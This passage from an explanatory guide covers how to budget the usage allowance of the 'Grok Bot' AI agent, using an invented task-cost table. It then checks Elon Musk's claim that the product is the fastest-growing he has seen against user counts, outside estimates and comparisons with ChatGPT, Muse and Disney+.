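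New users may be able to try Grok Bot before paying. The trial offered on the access screen is a small usage credit that lasts up to seven days and never turns into a paid plan, but a trial started through Apple's App Store becomes a paid plan unless the user cancels.

### Making a weekly budget

A user can find out what each task costs by watching the meter:

1. Open "Usage" at grok.com/dashboard, or "Usage & Billing" in Grok Bot's settings on an older plan. Note the percentage.
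2. Have a Bot do one normal task while nothing else is using the allowance. Note the new percentage and how much time the Bot saved, after subtracting the time spent checking its work.
3. Do the same for the week's other tasks. If a task is too small to move the meter, run it several times and divide.
4. Multiply each result by the number of times the task runs in a week.

Here is an invented example:

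| Task | Allowance per run | Runs per week | Weekly share | Minutes saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 2% | 5 | 10% | 60 |
| Researching suppliers | 6% | 3 | 18% | 90 |
| Checking the inbox | 0.5% | 60 | 30% | 20 |
| Watching a product's price | 1% | 28 | 28% | 10 |
| Drafting social media posts | 1% | 15 | 15% | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **101%** | **210** |

Invoices and research save the most time for the usage they take, so they should stay with the Bot. The inbox and price checks use more than half of the allowance to save half an hour. An email filter and a shop's price alert could probably replace them for free. A free chatbot can draft the posts. The Bot would then use only 28% of its allowance and still save two and a half hours a week.

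Users can also reduce what each task costs. The main advice in olegdater's thread is to start a new chat with the Bot for each task, using the "+" button. Several users couldn't find the right button, and one made a new group chat with a single Bot in it instead. An old chat costs nothing while it is idle, so users don't need to delete it. GitHub's *optimize chat usage*, written for a different AI tool, sensibly advises staying in the same conversation when the next request depends on earlier messages.

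The thread also recommends running routines hourly or a few times a day instead of every few minutes. It suggests handing coding work to Cursor's agents too, but that saves Grok Bot's allowance only on the older plans, where Cursor has its own allowance. On The X Subscription, the two share one allowance.

Leaving a good part of the allowance unused is wise, because tasks vary in how much they use and SpaceXSI may cut the allowance again. The user in the example would use 42.5% of it by running the inbox check three times each weekday and the price check once a day. That would still fit if the company halved the allowance.

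## Checking the claim that Grok Bot is the fastest-growing product

On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October 2026, Elon Musk told analysts that Grok Bot was "seeing the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen in my life." SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said on the same call that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the number in September. According to Osmonbekov, she said businesses were the fastest-growing category of users.

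Musk compared Grok Bot only with products he had seen, which is narrower than claiming a world record. ChatGPT is still a fair comparison, because he has seen it and co-founded its maker, OpenAI. His claim is hard to check mainly because he did not say what he was measuring.

### Choosing a measure

"Fastest-growing" could refer to accounts, daily users, paid weekly users or revenue. Accounts include people who signed up once and never came back. SpaceX's count of paid weekly users covers paying customers who used Grok Bot in a given week. A weekly count is normally higher than a daily one, because someone who opens the app only on Mondays is counted every week but on only one day in seven.

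Some other numbers sound impressive but say less about how many people use the product:

- **Bots.** SpaceXAI wrote on 3 September that customers had created millions of Bots within a few weeks. One person can create many. The investor Gavin Baker runs 17, according to 东方财富网's *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site.
- **Downloads.** The Android app had passed a million by 6 October, as Traderzeitung's *SpaceX* (2026) reported in a column by a SpaceX shareholder. Anyone can download the app, including people whose plan doesn't cover Grok Bot.
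- **Support tickets.** SpaceXSI reported a 175% increase in September. But it had just merged its support team with Cursor's, and the tickets cover all of their products.

Which product is growing fastest also depends on the period measured and on whether growth is counted as a percentage or as the number of users added. A product that goes from 1,000 users to 4,000 grows by 300%, while one that goes from 10 million to 20 million grows by 100% but adds over 3,000 times as many users.

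### The published figures

SpaceX gave its September count at an event in London. الإمارات اليوم's *بعد شهر من إطلاقه.. وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف* (2026), a report in an Emirati newspaper, gives the count as about 418,000 weekly users, up 14% in a week. The daily figures are estimates from outside sources, including Similarweb, a firm that measures web and app traffic. The site TIKR published them, and 凤凰网's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026) relayed them in Chinese.

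| Date in 2026 | Users | Measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Under 100,000 | Daily users | Outside estimate |
| Mid-September | About 418,000 | Weekly users | SpaceX |
| 20 September | About 155,000 | Daily users | Outside estimate |
| Early October | 800,000 | Paid weekly users | SpaceX |
| 26 October | Over 600,000 | Daily users | Outside estimate |

These rows switch between daily and weekly users, so they don't show that Grok Bot grew eightfold in a month and then lost a quarter of its users, as they would if read as one series.

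Even SpaceX's own two figures may not be comparable. The newspaper did not describe the 418,000 as paying users, and the September count may include some employees of large companies, who could use Grok Bot free for two weeks from 3 September even without a paid seat. But Shotwell said paid users had doubled, which implies about 400,000 in September, so both figures may use the same definition.

If they do, and SpaceX took them about three weeks apart, the number of users grew by roughly 24% a week, which compounds to about 150% a month. The 14% a week that the company reported for mid-September compounds to about 75% a month. In a late September interview, Musk said the user base was growing by about 100% a month, which is between the two. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól* noted that the company had published no detailed data to support his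 figure.

### How outsiders estimate daily users

Firms that estimate app use generally start with a sample of people whose devices share data on which apps they open. They then scale the result up to the whole population, often correcting it with other data. The articles on Grok Bot don't explain how these estimates were made, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose a sample of one million people represents two billion phone users, so each person in the sample stands for 2,000. If 300 of them open Grok Bot on a given day, the estimate is 600,000 daily users. An estimate of 155,000 would come from only about 78 people, so a few dozen more or fewer would change it a lot.

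The sample may also miss people who work with a Bot in Slack or let a routine run overnight, because they may never open the app. If the sample is mostly Android phones, it could have overstated the jump in use when Grok Bot reached Android.

The outside estimates are still useful because they don't come from SpaceX and, like its figures, show use rising quickly. 凤凰网 also reported that daily users had risen for 16 days in a row, the longest run since the launch. If the run ended on 26 October, the speed release of 16 October can't have started it, because the run had already begun by then.

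### How fast the estimates grew

From 20 September to 26 October is 36 days. The growth over that period works out as follows:

1. Divide the later figure by the earlier one: 600,000 ÷ 155,000 = 3.9.
2. Convert this to doublings. Two doublings would be a factor of 4, so 3.9 is slightly less than two, or about 1.95.
3. Divide the days by the doublings: 36 ÷ 1.95 = about 18 days per doubling.

At that rate, daily users roughly triple in a month. The result depends heavily on the September estimate. If the true September figure was 200,000, daily users only tripled over the 36 days and took about 23 days to double.

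The dated figures are a better basis than the growth rates in the article. 凤凰网 describes the rise since 20 September as almost a tripling in less than a month, but the rise was larger and took longer than that.

Fast percentage growth is easier from a small base. A product with 100,000 users can double by reaching another 100,000 people, and a single business deal or popular video may bring in a noticeable share of them. Grok Bot also had an advantage because the company kept opening it to existing subscribers to its cheaper plans. A product with 100 million users has no comparable group of people to add. The October pace cannot last long, because daily users would pass a billion by the middle of May 2027 if they kept doubling every 18 days.

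### Muse and ChatGPT

Meta launched Muse on 8 September, four weeks after Grok Bot. By late October, people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, reached a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

| Product | Time since launch | Users | Measure |
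|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | About 5 weeks | 418,000 | Weekly users |
| Grok Bot | About 8 weeks | 800,000 | Paid weekly users |
| Muse | About 6 weeks | Over 10 million | Accounts |
| ChatGPT | 5 days | 1 million | Users |
| ChatGPT | About 2 months | 100 million | Monthly users, estimated |

The measures differ, but not enough to explain the gaps. At about the same age, Muse had 24 times as many accounts as Grok Bot had weekly users. Grok Bot would have been ahead in weekly users only if fewer than one in 24 Muse accounts were used in a typical week. 东方财富网 made the same comparison and concluded that 600,000 users was not a satisfying number for an AI company.

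Grok Bot may have grown faster than ChatGPT in percentage terms over these periods. Its estimated daily users roughly tripled in a month. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, more than double its December level. But ChatGPT gained at least six million daily visitors in that month, while Grok Bot gained about 445,000 daily users in 36 days.

### The reply that Grok Bot has no free tier

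Musk has also written on X that Grok Bot's user numbers are growing faster than those of any product he has seen, and he stressed that it has no free version. The lack of a free version is his best argument, because people sign up for free products out of curiosity, and ChatGPT was free when it set its early records. Getting 800,000 people to use a product on a paid plan within eight weeks is much harder than getting them to open free accounts.

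But the argument is weaker than it sounds, because a paid weekly user has not necessarily paid for Grok Bot. Someone who already had a $20 Cursor plan for coding could try Grok Bot in September without spending more, and would count as a paid user that week. SpaceX has not said how many of the 800,000 subscribed for Grok Bot. Trials are a smaller problem, because they could inflate outside estimates of daily users but should not affect the count of paying customers if SpaceX leaves them out.

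Grok Bot also began with a large audience. SpaceX's Grok features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), and the company can promote Grok Bot to them on X. Less than 1% of that audience would account for all 800,000. Meta can promote Muse to an even larger audience, and Grok Bot's growth is still real, but it isn't purely a sign of how good the product is.

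Even among paid products, 800,000 is not a record. Disney reported 26.5 million paid subscribers to Disney+ less than seven weeks after the service launched in November 2019. The comparison is rough because Disney+ was much cheaper and also came bundled with other subscriptions, but it shows that charging money can't by itself explain why Grok Bot had fewer users than Muse.

### Revenue

东方财富网 estimated that 600,000 users paying $30 a month would bring in about $200 million a year. The same calculation for 800,000 paid weekly users gives $288 million. Either figure could be too low, because some customers pay $100 or $200 a month, or too high, because some would have paid for Grok or Cursor anyway.

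SpaceX's accounts don't show whether the claim is true. Revenue at its "Super Intelligence" division rose from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.56 billion a year later. Osmonbekov attributed much of the increase to renting out data centers. If 800,000 customers each paid $30 a month, they would bring in $72 million a quarter, or about 1% of the division's revenue.

### Where the claim holds

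| Measure | Does Musk's claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Accounts or total users | No. ChatGPT grew far faster, and Muse probably did too |
| Daily users, in people gained | No. ChatGPT gained many more in a month |
| Daily users, in percent | Possibly, for September and October, if the outside estimates are right |
| Paid weekly users | Unclear. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have published a comparable early count |
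| Revenue | Unclear. SpaceX does not report Grok Bot's revenue separately |

Musk may have meant percentage growth, as he did in September when he spoke of 100% a month. His statement could then be an honest description of what he had seen, but it is wrong as a claim about the number of people a product has attracted.

### November and December

No newer user count seems to have appeared by early December. Osmonbekov's article of 3 November still used Shotwell's figure from early October. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reported on 7 December that Grok's growth had largely stalled, but the article compared chatbots, so this is not evidence about Grok Bot.

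The missing months matter because SpaceXSI tightened usage limits around the start of November. Some subscribers may have left as a result, while version 1.0 may have attracted others. The October figures can't show which effect was larger.

These figures also don't show how many people keep using the product, which matters more to a prospective buyer than how many try it. Musk told analysts that people were using Grok Bot "more per week," not less. That is encouraging, but average use could also rise because light users had given up. A better test would be the share of September's new users who were still active in December. SpaceX is due to report its fourth-quarter results early in 2027. If it gives a new total then, it can be fairly compared with October's 800,000 paid weekly users only if the definition is the same.
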